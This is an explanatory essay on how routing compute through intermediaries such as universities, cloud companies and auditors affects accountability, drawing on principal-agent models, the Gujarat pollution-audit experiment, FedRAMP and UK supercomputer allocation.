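# How allocating compute through intermediaries affects accountability for its use

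## What it means to allocate compute through an intermediary

Compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) or science, and engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or operations per second. Large machines are expensive and usually can't serve everyone who wants to use them, so their funders have to decide who gets access. Funders often leave part of that decision to an intermediary. Suppose a ministry of science pays for a supercomputer. A university houses and runs it, and awards 100,000 chip-hours to a professor who studies how proteins fold. The professor has a doctoral student write the program and start the jobs. If the student wastes a third of the hours on a badly written program, or lets a friend's start-up use them, the ministry will find out only if someone at the university notices and reports it.

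With a direct grant, there are no links between the ministry and the student. The ministry runs the machine itself, takes applications from individual researchers and gives the student an account in her own name. Its staff can see when each job starts and ends and how many chips it uses, and they can close the account the same afternoon. But they also have to read applications in fields they know nothing about. Every scheme that allocates compute through intermediaries raises the question of how the extra links affect monitoring, incentives and responsibility when something goes wrong.

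### The terms

An allocation is a grant of a stated amount of a resource to a stated holder, usually for a stated purpose and period, such as the professor's 100,000 hours for protein research this year. A quota is an upper limit on how much a holder, a group or a country may have or use, and it need not come with any supply. The principal, here the ministry, grants the resource and wants it used in a certain way. An agent acts for the principal but has its own interests and information. The end user consumes the resource. An intermediary stands between the principal and the end user and passes the resource on, checks its use, or does both. The university and the professor are both intermediaries, and the student is the end user. Lending hours to the start-up is diversion, which means use by a party or for a purpose that the grant did not allow, while the badly written program only wastes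 hours.

Accountability needs a more careful definition, because in political talk the word can mean anything from openness to courteous service. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office, so it need not be the principal. It also need not impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

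Accountability differs from merely supplying information because it includes the possibility of consequences. A university that publishes a monthly chart of machine use is transparent, but on Bovens's definition nobody has yet held it to account. Control also differs from accountability. If the machine's software stops every job once the professor's hours run out, the ministry has controlled her use without asking her to explain anything.

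Bovens also describes chains of such relationships. Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that delegated to it. Everyone in the middle is an agent of the group above and a principal to the group below. In the supercomputer chain, the professor answers to the university for her hours, and the student answers to her.

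This creates what Bovens, following earlier work, calls the problem of many hands, in which an outsider can't easily tell who contributed what. He lists four ways for a forum to deal with it, all of which apply to the diverted hours. The ministry can hold the university liable as a body, without having to find a culprit. It can summon the head of the university, who takes the blame publicly and then deals with the professor internally. It can treat any member of the research group as answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt except in small bodies that decide together. Or it can work out what each person did and judge each accordingly. Bovens thinks this last approach is the fairest. It also needs the most information, and in a long chain the intermediary holds most of it.

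### Four kinds of intermediary

The intermediary may be a state body, such as a research council or a national agency, that receives public compute and divides it among applicants. It may be a host institution, typically a university or a laboratory, that houses the machine or employs the people who use it. It may be a commercial cloud company that rents out time on its own chips, sometimes with a public subsidy. Or it may be an industry group that holds a common allowance and divides it among its members, as some groups of fishing boats in New England do with their allowed catch.

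Intermediaries differ in whom they have to please. Officials in a state body answer to a minister, while a host institution works alongside its users and wants them to do well. An industry group consists of its users or works for them, so it is being asked to police its own members. A cloud company earns money from the customers it would have to report.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) describes cloud companies as "both intermediaries and agents" because they pass on computing power, which they often buy from other firms, but also set prices and choose customers. The paper proposes that governments use these companies to oversee the developers of the most advanced AI models. The companies would secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut customers off. In that arrangement the government takes the principal's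 place, although it never owned the chips and grants only permission to use them.

### Why grantors accept the extra links

The most obvious reason to allocate compute through an intermediary is local knowledge. A professor knows which of her students writes efficient code and which failed experiment deserves a second attempt, and no official in the capital does. She can also use that knowledge to hide a poor decision, which is a central problem in formal models of delegation.

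Heim and colleagues put more weight on administrative cost. Cloud companies already record who rents what for billing, so a regulator that relies on those records does not have to create its own. Airlines and banks offer precedents. Under government rules, airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding, while banks verify their customers and act against illicit transfers. But part of the saving would go on overseeing the cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want spot checks and investigations of these companies, perhaps with licences as well, and concede that the government would probably need more capacity to carry them out.

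The remaining reason is political consent. A university may accept a ministry's machine more readily if its own committee chooses the users, and a country may accept foreign oversight more readily if its own authorities carry it out. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for America's allies. A cloud company would report on a customer to the government of the customer's own country, which might then share some of the information with the US government. The extra step would probably add some delay, but allies might never agree to a more direct arrangement.

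### Why anyone can ration compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to ration than a published algorithm, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. The paper describes hardware as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and adds that a handful of firms dominate the supply chain for advanced chips.

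Compute is detectable because large AI systems need large buildings and a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip of the time, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because a user must either own chips or rent time on someone else's, and whoever holds the chips can cut off a renter. It is rivalrous because chip capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speed, memory and connections have known specifications, whereas talent has no good unit of measurement.

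Each property works a little differently when an intermediary holds the machine. Whoever has the chips has the power to exclude users, so a ministry that has handed its supercomputer to a university must ask the university to shut a user out. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and that the owner would have to monitor and report the work. Quantity is the easiest of the three to report to whoever allocated the compute, but a total of 100,000 chip-hours does not show whether they produced excellent science or very little.

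### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues asked how much a cloud company could learn about a customer without reading the customer's code or data. They drew on privacy policies, technical literature and interviews held with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. How much a company can learn varies a good deal with the kind of record.

| Record | Does the company hold it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
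|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware rented and hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Some companies do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | Normally no, by design | The company has nothing to check |

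The amount of compute a customer used can be estimated from the bill by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time rented and utilisation (the share of the machine that is actually computing). Heim and colleagues apply this method to the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 American order on AI, which was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training one model. They estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach it. At the chip's nominal speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the total is nearer 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so their figures overshoot the threshold somewhat. The bill alone gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because it does not show whether the customer did one large run, did several smaller ones or left chips idle.

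To tell a large training run from other work, the company has to look at how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little communication with the outside world. Running a finished model for the public should look different. In one test they cite, software identified which of ten model designs a job was using with 95% accuracy. They doubt that accuracy would be as high in a commercial data centre, since researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer who wants to hide can also alter the pattern of the work or split it among several companies.

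A job's purpose is much harder to establish. The company can ask what a job is for and check whether the answer fits the size and type of work, but a training run for a model meant to design medicines may look the same as an equally large run for one meant to design poisons. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody could verify what kind of data a model was trained on without access to the customer's code or data. They hoped this might change with "confidential computing", in which special hardware lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

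If a firm rents 1,000 chips from a cloud company and sublets them, the company's billing records also don't show who is using the chips. Finding out who is behind the firm takes a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a supplier meets its duty to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls it. These checks also matter for US export controls. Heim and colleagues think a thorough check is feasible for the few customers who rent at the largest scale, although detecting a well-funded deceiver may take the kind of commissioned intelligence report that banks use for risky clients.

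Both 2024 papers were mainly about training, where customers are few and jobs are long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, preprint, September 2026) examines models already in service, which answer enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other software. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon now all produce a usage record for every request, including the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also tie requests to an account, though Ansari notes that this falls short of full KYC. Their location records show where a request entered the system and where the company routed it, but do not prove which chips processed it. Ansari also lists Executive Order 14110 as revoked, so the American scheme that Heim and colleagues hoped to extend has lost its legal basis.

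Records of how much customers use are now very detailed. A company that sells answers from a model can also see more about how they are used than one that only rents out chips can. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for 30 days by default to watch for abuse, and customers need its approval to have their content left out. But such a company still lacks a clear view of its customers' own customers, because an app with a million users may reach the model through a single account. None of the four companies yet offers the proof that confidential computing can provide through its ordinary model service, where it would help.

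Ansari rates the usage records as deployable today, meaning that the commercial technology exists. He does not claim that the technology would withstand dishonesty, and he finds none of the twenty mechanisms in his survey adequate when the party running the model is a state-level adversary. The ratings are largely his own judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

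### Five questions to ask of any chain

The same five questions apply whether the resource is chip-hours, carbon allowances or fish.

1. **Who grants the resource?** A ministry that paid for a supercomputer can decline to pay for the next one. A government that merely regulates a cloud company has only its permission to take back.
2. **Who sees its use?** In the university chain the operators see hours and the professor sees results. The ministry sees whatever they choose to send, unless it has inspectors or access to the logs.
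3. **Who gains from misreporting?** A university hoping for a larger machine has a reason to describe the present one as full of good work. The gain can also be shared, which invites collusion, an open or tacit agreement between intermediary and end user to keep information from the principal. Heim and colleagues consider the temptation unusually strong where a cloud company and an AI developer are the same firm or close partners.
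4. **Who can withdraw it?** Cloud companies can close an account at once and often do. Stopping one particular model while leaving the rest of the customer's work alone was, in 2024, impossible without looking at the customer's code or data.
5. **Who bears the loss?** When the student wastes 30,000 hours, taxpayers have paid for them and some other researcher has waited in the queue. The professor may lose a paper. The university, which was best placed to notice, may lose nothing at all.

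## How an added link changes monitoring and incentives

A university that loses nothing when a student diverts chip-hours has little reason to look for diversion, even if it can monitor the machine closely. An added link can therefore give someone a better view of how the compute is used and still leave the principal less informed. A small model shows how these two effects trade off. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real machine.

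### The model in numbers

Suppose a user gains g = 40 by misusing an allocation, perhaps by running a friend's commercial jobs on hours meant for research. The principal detects misuse with probability p and then imposes a penalty F = 100. A user who cares only about money will misuse the hours whenever g is larger than p × F. If a distant principal monitoring alone catches 30% of misuse, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so misuse leaves the user 10 better off on average.

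If an intermediary monitors the user in the principal's place, it sees 60% of misuse because it works closer to the user. But it reports only a share r of what it sees, so the principal learns of misuse with probability 0.6r. This exceeds the 30% detected under direct oversight when r is above 1/2. Deterrence requires a higher r, because the expected penalty, now 60r, reaches the user's gain of 40 only when r is 2/3. If the intermediary reports 60% of what it sees, the principal learns of 36% of misuse, but the expected penalty of 36 is still too low to deter the user.

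These thresholds assume that the principal stops monitoring once it uses an intermediary. If the principal keeps monitoring, and the two catch cases independently, the chance of detection is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6r. The intermediary then has to report only about 24% of what it sees to deter misuse. Much of the danger in delegation therefore arises because the principal stops monitoring, though saving on monitoring is often why it delegated.

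Each further link also reduces how much information gets through. Suppose a department sees the misuse and tells the university, which tells the ministry, and each passes on 80% of what it knows. Only 64% of what the department saw reaches the ministry. The expected penalty is then 38.4, which is again less than the gain from misuse.

### What it takes to make an intermediary report

The intermediary chooses r, which we have so far treated as fixed. Suppose each report costs the intermediary 10 in lost fees because the offended customer goes elsewhere. The principal audits 10% of the intermediary's cases, and an audit always uncovers any concealment. If the penalty for concealment is S, staying silent saves the intermediary 10 but costs it 0.1 × S on average, so S must be at least 100 for reporting to be worthwhile.

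A user who would lose 100 if reported might pay the intermediary up to 100 to stay silent. If the principal audits 10% of cases, the penalty for silence has to be 1,000 to offset that bribe, plus another 100 to offset the fees the intermediary would lose by reporting. Many intermediaries couldn't pay that much. A firm with assets of 200 can lose at most 200, so its expected penalty is at most 20, and a bribe of a little over 10 is enough to keep it silent. The principal could make up the difference by auditing more often, but it would have to audit 55% of cases and would then be doing most of the monitoring itself. It could also look for intermediaries that can pay larger penalties, as when the members of a New England fishing group are jointly liable for one another's catch.

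Jean Tirole analysed the general problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which set the pattern for later work on collusion in three-level organisations. A principal employs a supervisor to find out how productive an agent is. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof and sometimes learns nothing, and can hide proof but can't forge it. When the proof would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it. Tirole's remedy is for the principal to reward the supervisor for disclosure with at least as much as the agent would offer for silence. This prevents bribes but raises the principal's costs.

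In the numerical example, an intermediary that can afford a penalty of only 100 will report if the principal also gives it the user's fine as a reward. It nets 90 by reporting, which brings in 100 but loses it 10 in fees, and at most 90 by staying silent, which brings a bribe of up to 100 but an expected penalty of 10. Any slightly larger reward therefore makes reporting more profitable.

Tirole also found that the principal may do better by reducing what the agent has at stake, because the agent will then pay less to hide evidence. The same applies to fines on users. If the intermediary reported everything, a fine of 67 would deter misuse as well as a fine of 100 does, because 0.6 × 67 is about 40. The lower fine would also cut the largest possible bribe by a third. Where an intermediary holds the evidence, raising the fine mainly increases what users would pay the intermediary to stay silent.

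The cost of collusion to the principal depends on the kind of evidence. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort, and showed that possible collusion does not raise the principal's costs when the supervisor's report is "hard" information. An invoice for chip-hours is fairly hard, at least if the intermediary can't edit the records behind it. A professor's opinion that a student's jobs served the approved project is soft, so a reward for reporting could tempt her to invent offences as well as disclose them.

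*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misstate its findings from paying it in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel show that a principal can disregard the second kind of collusion if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Where looking is expensive, this kind is harder to detect than a suppressed report. In the model, the bribe lowers the 60% but may leave r at 1. An auditor who goes through the intermediary's files will find no hidden evidence, because nobody collected any, and can detect the collusion only by going back to the user and measuring again.

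### Why a principal may still gain

Despite the problems above, Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, found that delegation can be profitable even when the intermediary sees no better than the principal. In his model, the principal and the supervisor have the same means of monitoring, neither can commit in advance to using them, and whoever monitors keeps the result private. Delegation is profitable under these conditions for two reasons.

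In Strausz's model, a principal benefits in two ways from delegating monitoring to a supervisor. She can adjust the worker's and supervisor's incentives separately, which Strausz calls the incentive effect. She can also make wage promises that nobody would believe if she did the monitoring herself, which Strausz calls the commitment effect. An employer who alone sees the evidence can deny having seen good work and keep the bonus, but a separate supervisor gives her less scope to do this. If the supervisor and worker can collude, rewards have to be limited, which weakens the commitment effect, but the incentive effect is enough to keep delegation profitable.

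A government would like to promise a particular pattern of tax audits, but the public can't verify how it divides the audit budget, and once taxpayers have filed honestly, the audits look like a waste of money. *Delegation as Commitment* shows that the government can do as well as if it could commit to the whole detailed policy by delegating audits to a manager whose pay depends on totals the public can see. Keeping control of the audits and promising only the totals doesn't achieve this. A ministry that finds it embarrassing to close a famous professor's compute account might similarly benefit from delegating such decisions to an allocation office whose budget depends on published figures.

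These results depend on how each model is set up. In Asseyer (2020), the principal chooses what information the supervisor receives, and collusion is again possible. The principal should leave all dealings with the agent to the supervisor if the supervisor has a large budget or the output is worth little. If the budget is small and the output is valuable, the principal should communicate with both directly. On this account, full delegation is least suitable when the most valuable allocations pass through the smallest firms.

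Political scientists have a looser model of the same three-party relationship. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, where most earlier work had only the regulator and the target. The target is the party whose conduct the regulator wants to change, here the end user. Certifiers and accounting firms are typical intermediaries, and a regulator may want them to be independent, among other things. Writers on regulation had long worried about capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and adding a third party creates more ways for capture to happen. The target may capture the intermediary while the regulator stays honest, and the intermediary may gain influence over a regulator that depends on it.

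### Reputation, repeated dealing and honest mistakes

The worked example has a single user, a single offence and no errors. Each omission matters, and they don't all push the same way.

Reporting a customer costs an intermediary more when that customer would have kept buying. If the customer would have stayed for five years at 10 a year, a report costs the intermediary 50, and the penalty needed to make it report rises from 100 to 500, even without a bribe. But an intermediary that expects years of business also has more to lose. If its licence is worth 1,000 in future profits, the threat of withdrawing it can deter the intermediary as a fine would, even if it could never pay such a fine in cash. Short-lived firms are hard to deter because they have neither the cash to pay a large fine nor many future profits to lose.

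Reputation could help or hurt accountability, depending on who selects the intermediary. An intermediary wants to be known for accuracy if the principal selects it, but may want to be known for leniency if users do.

The most serious omission is honest error by the intermediary. Suppose it detects 60% of misuse but also mistakes 5% of honest users for offenders, and the principal punishes every report without checking. Honest users now face an expected penalty of 5r, so behaving well lowers a user's expected penalty by only 55r, and r has to reach about 73% instead of 67% to deter misuse. The injustice to honest users is worse than the loss of deterrence. Among 1,000 users of whom 20 are cheating, an intermediary that reported everyone it suspected would report 12 guilty users and 49 innocent ones. The principal would need to investigate before punishing anyone, and an intermediary that feared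 a penalty of 1,000 for each missed case would probably report on the slightest suspicion.

### A field test in Gujarat

An experiment on factory pollution in western India provides direct evidence on whether intermediaries respond to incentives of this kind. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, run with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulated about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visited each of these plants in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

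The plant chose the auditor and paid it. As safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and the plants were in effect paying them to do so.

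The sample was all 473 plants subject to such audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones, choosing at random. Under the new rules four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the fee.
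- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the repeat readings, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have preferred to report readings that passed without looking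 too good.

The pattern across all pollutants was similar if less extreme. The percentages here follow from the study's regression estimates and are approximate.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, when engineers measured again |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% |
| New rules | 67% | 62% |

These figures give a rough value for r. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings exceeded the limit but auditors reported only 15%, so they disclosed around a third of the violations. Under the new rules they disclosed more than four-fifths. The calculation is crude because it lets false alarms offset concealed violations, and the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 came from invented numbers. Still, the change is large enough to turn a nearly useless intermediary into a good one.

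Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the change didn't simply come from better auditors moving to the reformed plants. The finding also counts against the idea that auditors had been honest but incompetent.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all the measurable improvement was in water pollution, and it came largely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between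 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The worst polluters responded and the moderate ones did not, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. In the model's terms, the reform raised r, and users responded where F was large. Honest auditing would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

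The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every reformed plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor can't afford the measurements if the fee is too low, and if no one repeats the readings, it can keep a proper fee without doing the work. Pay for accuracy may have had a separate effect, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But that comparison is over time, not between randomly assigned groups. The researchers also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

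The board adopted the reform after the experiment, but slowly. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, in 2012 the board's leadership approved random assignment, preset fees and repeat checks by academic auditors, but it did not put them into effect until January 2015.

### Assessors of American government cloud services

The United States relies on an arrangement much like Gujarat's old one to check the cloud services its agencies use. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a small office in the General Services Administration, authorises cloud products for government use after an accredited outside firm assesses their security. In 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the company under assessment hires and pays that firm, and FedRAMP has stated that cloud companies bear the cost. The General Services Administration denies that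 this creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

ProPublica examined the nearly five-year review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High. FedRAMP reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers, but never got the detail they wanted. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, privately admitted in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

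FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence anything they didn't want to tell their clients or put in a report. An assessor loses no fees by giving a private warning, so the 10 in the model falls to nearly zero and r should rise. People who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that the channel brought out problems the government might never have heard of, but that it also undermined the point of having independent assessors. The formal report, which other agencies rely on, can stay favourable while assessors share their doubts privately.

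FedRAMP could also penalise Kratos, and it put the company on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. It had less power over Microsoft, because agencies could use the product while the review continued, and by late 2024 many did. The last team of reviewers examined only two of the product's many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the product, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, partly because a refusal would have disrupted agencies that already depended on it. By then the threat of F was no longer credible, and a higher r could not have made it credible again.

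The case is less conclusive than Gujarat's because it relies heavily on former insiders, it concerns one product, and nobody randomly assigned assessors to see whether their reports would change. It also concerns security rather than misuse of an allocation. But it is closely connected to AI, since federal agencies are now buying AI tools that run in the cloud. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, counts the payment of assessors among the lessons of the government's earlier rush to the cloud.

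### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He worried that responsibility can spread so widely that no one can be held to it. Like Bovens after him, he preferred to judge each person separately, asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He gave little weight to an official's plea that somebody else would have done the same.

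If one reviewer catches 60% of faults, a second, equally careful reviewer raises the total to 84%, adding only 24 percentage points for the same work. Both know this, so either may decide to rely on the other. Sharing the blame further weakens their incentive to check. A penalty of 1,000 split equally among five bodies is 200 each, and at a 10% audit rate each expects to lose 20, which a modest favour could outweigh.

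Microsoft's authorisation had at least three such reviewers. The outside assessor had recommended the product, and the Justice Department had done its own evaluation and started using it in 2020. Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, said at a December 2023 meeting that FedRAMP should essentially accept those findings, according to minutes seen by ProPublica. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted an assessor it had approved, it should have raised that with the assessor. The General Services Administration now says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. ProPublica found that many of those agencies don't have the staff for a thorough review. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees left.

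## UK research computing: reserved hours and useful work

An intermediary can report everything it records and still leave the funder uninformed if it records the wrong thing. This is nearly the case in British research computing, where facilities count the hours each project reserves but the government wants to know how much useful work those hours produce.

### From the ministry to the user

Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) now decides with UKRI on awards of computing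 time.

Isambard-AI, the largest of the machines, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and belongs to the University of Bristol's computing service. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) puts public investment in Isambard-AI and a smaller Cambridge machine at roughly £350 million by 2030.

Applicants face closer scrutiny when they ask for more. UKRI offers newcomers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months through its Gateway route. Small firms can get up to 20,000 through Rapid Access, for which UKRI (2025) promised a light-touch review by one member of the delivery team. The *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Its budget of 8 million hours equals about two months of Isambard-AI running at full capacity. Applicants had to review up to five proposals from a separate pool, so they couldn't gain by marking down a competitor.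 Officials made the final choice, using a partial lottery among the strong applications.

Once a project has its hours, oversight falls mostly to Bristol and the project leader. Every new user must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which form a contract between Bristol and the user's employer. The user confirms that she has the authority to sign for her employer, though a doctoral student may not have it. The employer is then responsible for everything that happens under its accounts. This is corporate liability, the first of Bovens's four approaches to the problem of many hands.

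The employer must also help Bristol supply any information that UKRI or the government requires, and must answer reasonable questions about its data and software so that Bristol can check compliance. Commercial cloud companies normally can't see their customers' work in this way. If Bristol or UKRI suspects a breach, Bristol can suspend the user and raise it with the project leader. But it may be hard to say what counts as a breach, because the terms forbid commercial use while Rapid Access exists to help small firms develop products before launch.

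The project leader has few ways to control how members use their hours. According to the University of Bristol's *Accounting* guidance, she can see how many hours each member has used but can't cap anyone's use. She can remove a member, but that member's running jobs continue until she asks Bristol's staff to kill them. Bristol can't alter most awards, and its staff refer requests for more hours to whichever body made the award. So the funder controls the allocation without monitoring the chips, which Bristol can do as their operator.

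The government is also piloting a longer chain of intermediaries that includes commercial cloud companies. Under the *Cloud access call* (2026), DBIST planned to choose around 20 small firms, and the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, gives each up to £400,000 of credits to spend with an approved cloud company. Users who break the operating procedures risk prosecution and even prison, but firms can withdraw from the evaluation at any time. The evaluation relies on surveys and interviews, and DBIST receives the answers in aggregated, anonymous form unless it obtains explicit permission. Anonymity may well encourage frank answers, but it prevents DBIST from using them to hold a particular firm to account.

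### Reserved chips and busy chips

Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues studied how British facilities award and account for computing time in *FAIR-Compute* (2026). Between February and June 2026, they interviewed people at seven organisations, including a university cluster, several national facilities, UKRI and DSIT. They also surveyed ten people: six who ran or supported machines and four who worked in funding, policy or institutional roles. Such a survey can reveal possible problems but not how common they are among users.

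The researchers asked facilities for anonymised logs of past jobs to test different ways of sharing a machine. They obtained no British logs in time because of privacy concerns, administration and the effort involved. So they used records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in Indiana, and generated busier artificial workloads from them.

Zachariadis and colleagues' main finding is that British records show occupancy, the share of a machine that jobs have reserved, but not utilisation, the share that is actually computing. Suppose a researcher reserves 100 chips for 10 hours, but the chips compute for only 4 hours and wait for data for the other 6. The facility charges her project 1,000 chip-hours, and she gets 400 chip-hours of computing. Zachariadis and colleagues want facilities to publish utilisation divided by occupancy, which here would be 40%.

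The usual records don't show whether a project made use of the hours it reserved. A quarterly report on ARCHER2, the national flagship supercomputer, lists each project's jobs, the units it used and its allocation (ARCHER2, 2025). One project ran 521 jobs and used about 205,000 units, more than its allocation of about 157,000 for the quarter. It was running ahead of schedule, but the report doesn't show whether its processors were busy.

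Zachariadis and colleagues argue that charging for occupancy, meaning all reserved time whether or not the chips are busy, rewards users who ask for too much. This seems counterintuitive, because a charge for idle chips should discourage people from reserving them, whereas charging only for busy time would make idle reservations free.

Users aren't charged for some over-requesting, which is part of the answer. They must give a time limit for each job, and on many systems the scheduler, the software that sets the order in which jobs run, kills a job that reaches its limit. A researcher who expects a job to take 6 hours may therefore ask for 12. Isambard-AI charges only for the time a job holds the machine, so if the job finishes in 6 hours, she isn't charged for the other 6. She may wait longer in the queue, since a long reservation is harder to fit in, but the longer limit makes her less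 likely to lose her work.

Idle chips use up credits, but the researcher got those credits for free and they may soon expire. Idle chips can even help her if the funder treats reserved hours as evidence of use. Suppose her project has 1,200 chip-hours for the quarter and must use at least 80% of them. The wasteful job above takes its recorded use to 83%, so nobody questions it. If she rewrites the program so that the same work takes 400 chip-hours, and she has nothing else to run, recorded use falls to 33% and she has to explain the shortfall, even though she has saved 600 chip-hours that somebody else could have used.

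Other users bear much of the burden of slow jobs. In one simulation, Zachariadis and colleagues shortened the running times of 20% of jobs on a crowded machine. The average wait across all jobs fell from 222 minutes to 195. Many jobs they hadn't altered also changed places in the queue, and some moved further back.

A fuller machine can produce less of the science its funder wants. In another simulation, the researchers gave 500 jobs deadlines and scientific values totalling 2,388 units. Ordinary scheduling rules kept the machine about 82% full, finished about 340 jobs on time and preserved roughly two-thirds of the value. A benchmark schedule built with advance knowledge of every job finished all 500 on time while keeping the machine only 61% full. No real scheduler has that much information, and the values were invented, so the simulation can't show how much value real facilities lose.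 One facility director told the researchers that scientific results were "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used".

The interviews are good evidence of what the facilities record, because the interviewees run them, but much weaker evidence of how much time is wasted. Zachariadis and colleagues give no measured figure for idle reserved time on any British machine, and could hardly have produced one without logs. As a remedy, they propose a common standard for recording what each job requested and consumed, at a first estimate of £140,000, and a published efficiency measure for another £50,000, both small sums compared with the £350 million being spent on the machines.

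### Shares at JASMIN and credits at DiRAC

British facilities ration computing in different ways. JASMIN serves environmental science, and DiRAC serves theoretical physics, astronomy and cosmology from four sites. The comparison below draws on the interviews by Zachariadis and colleagues.

| | JASMIN | DiRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcest resource | Storage (60–80 petabytes) | Processor and chip time |
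| How groups get computing time | Each consortium has a share of the machine | A committee awards credits after peer review |
| What happens to unused time | Other users, including those of other facilities, can take it | It expires at the end of the quarter |
| Response to low use | Minimal | Review below 50% for small projects or 80% for large ones |

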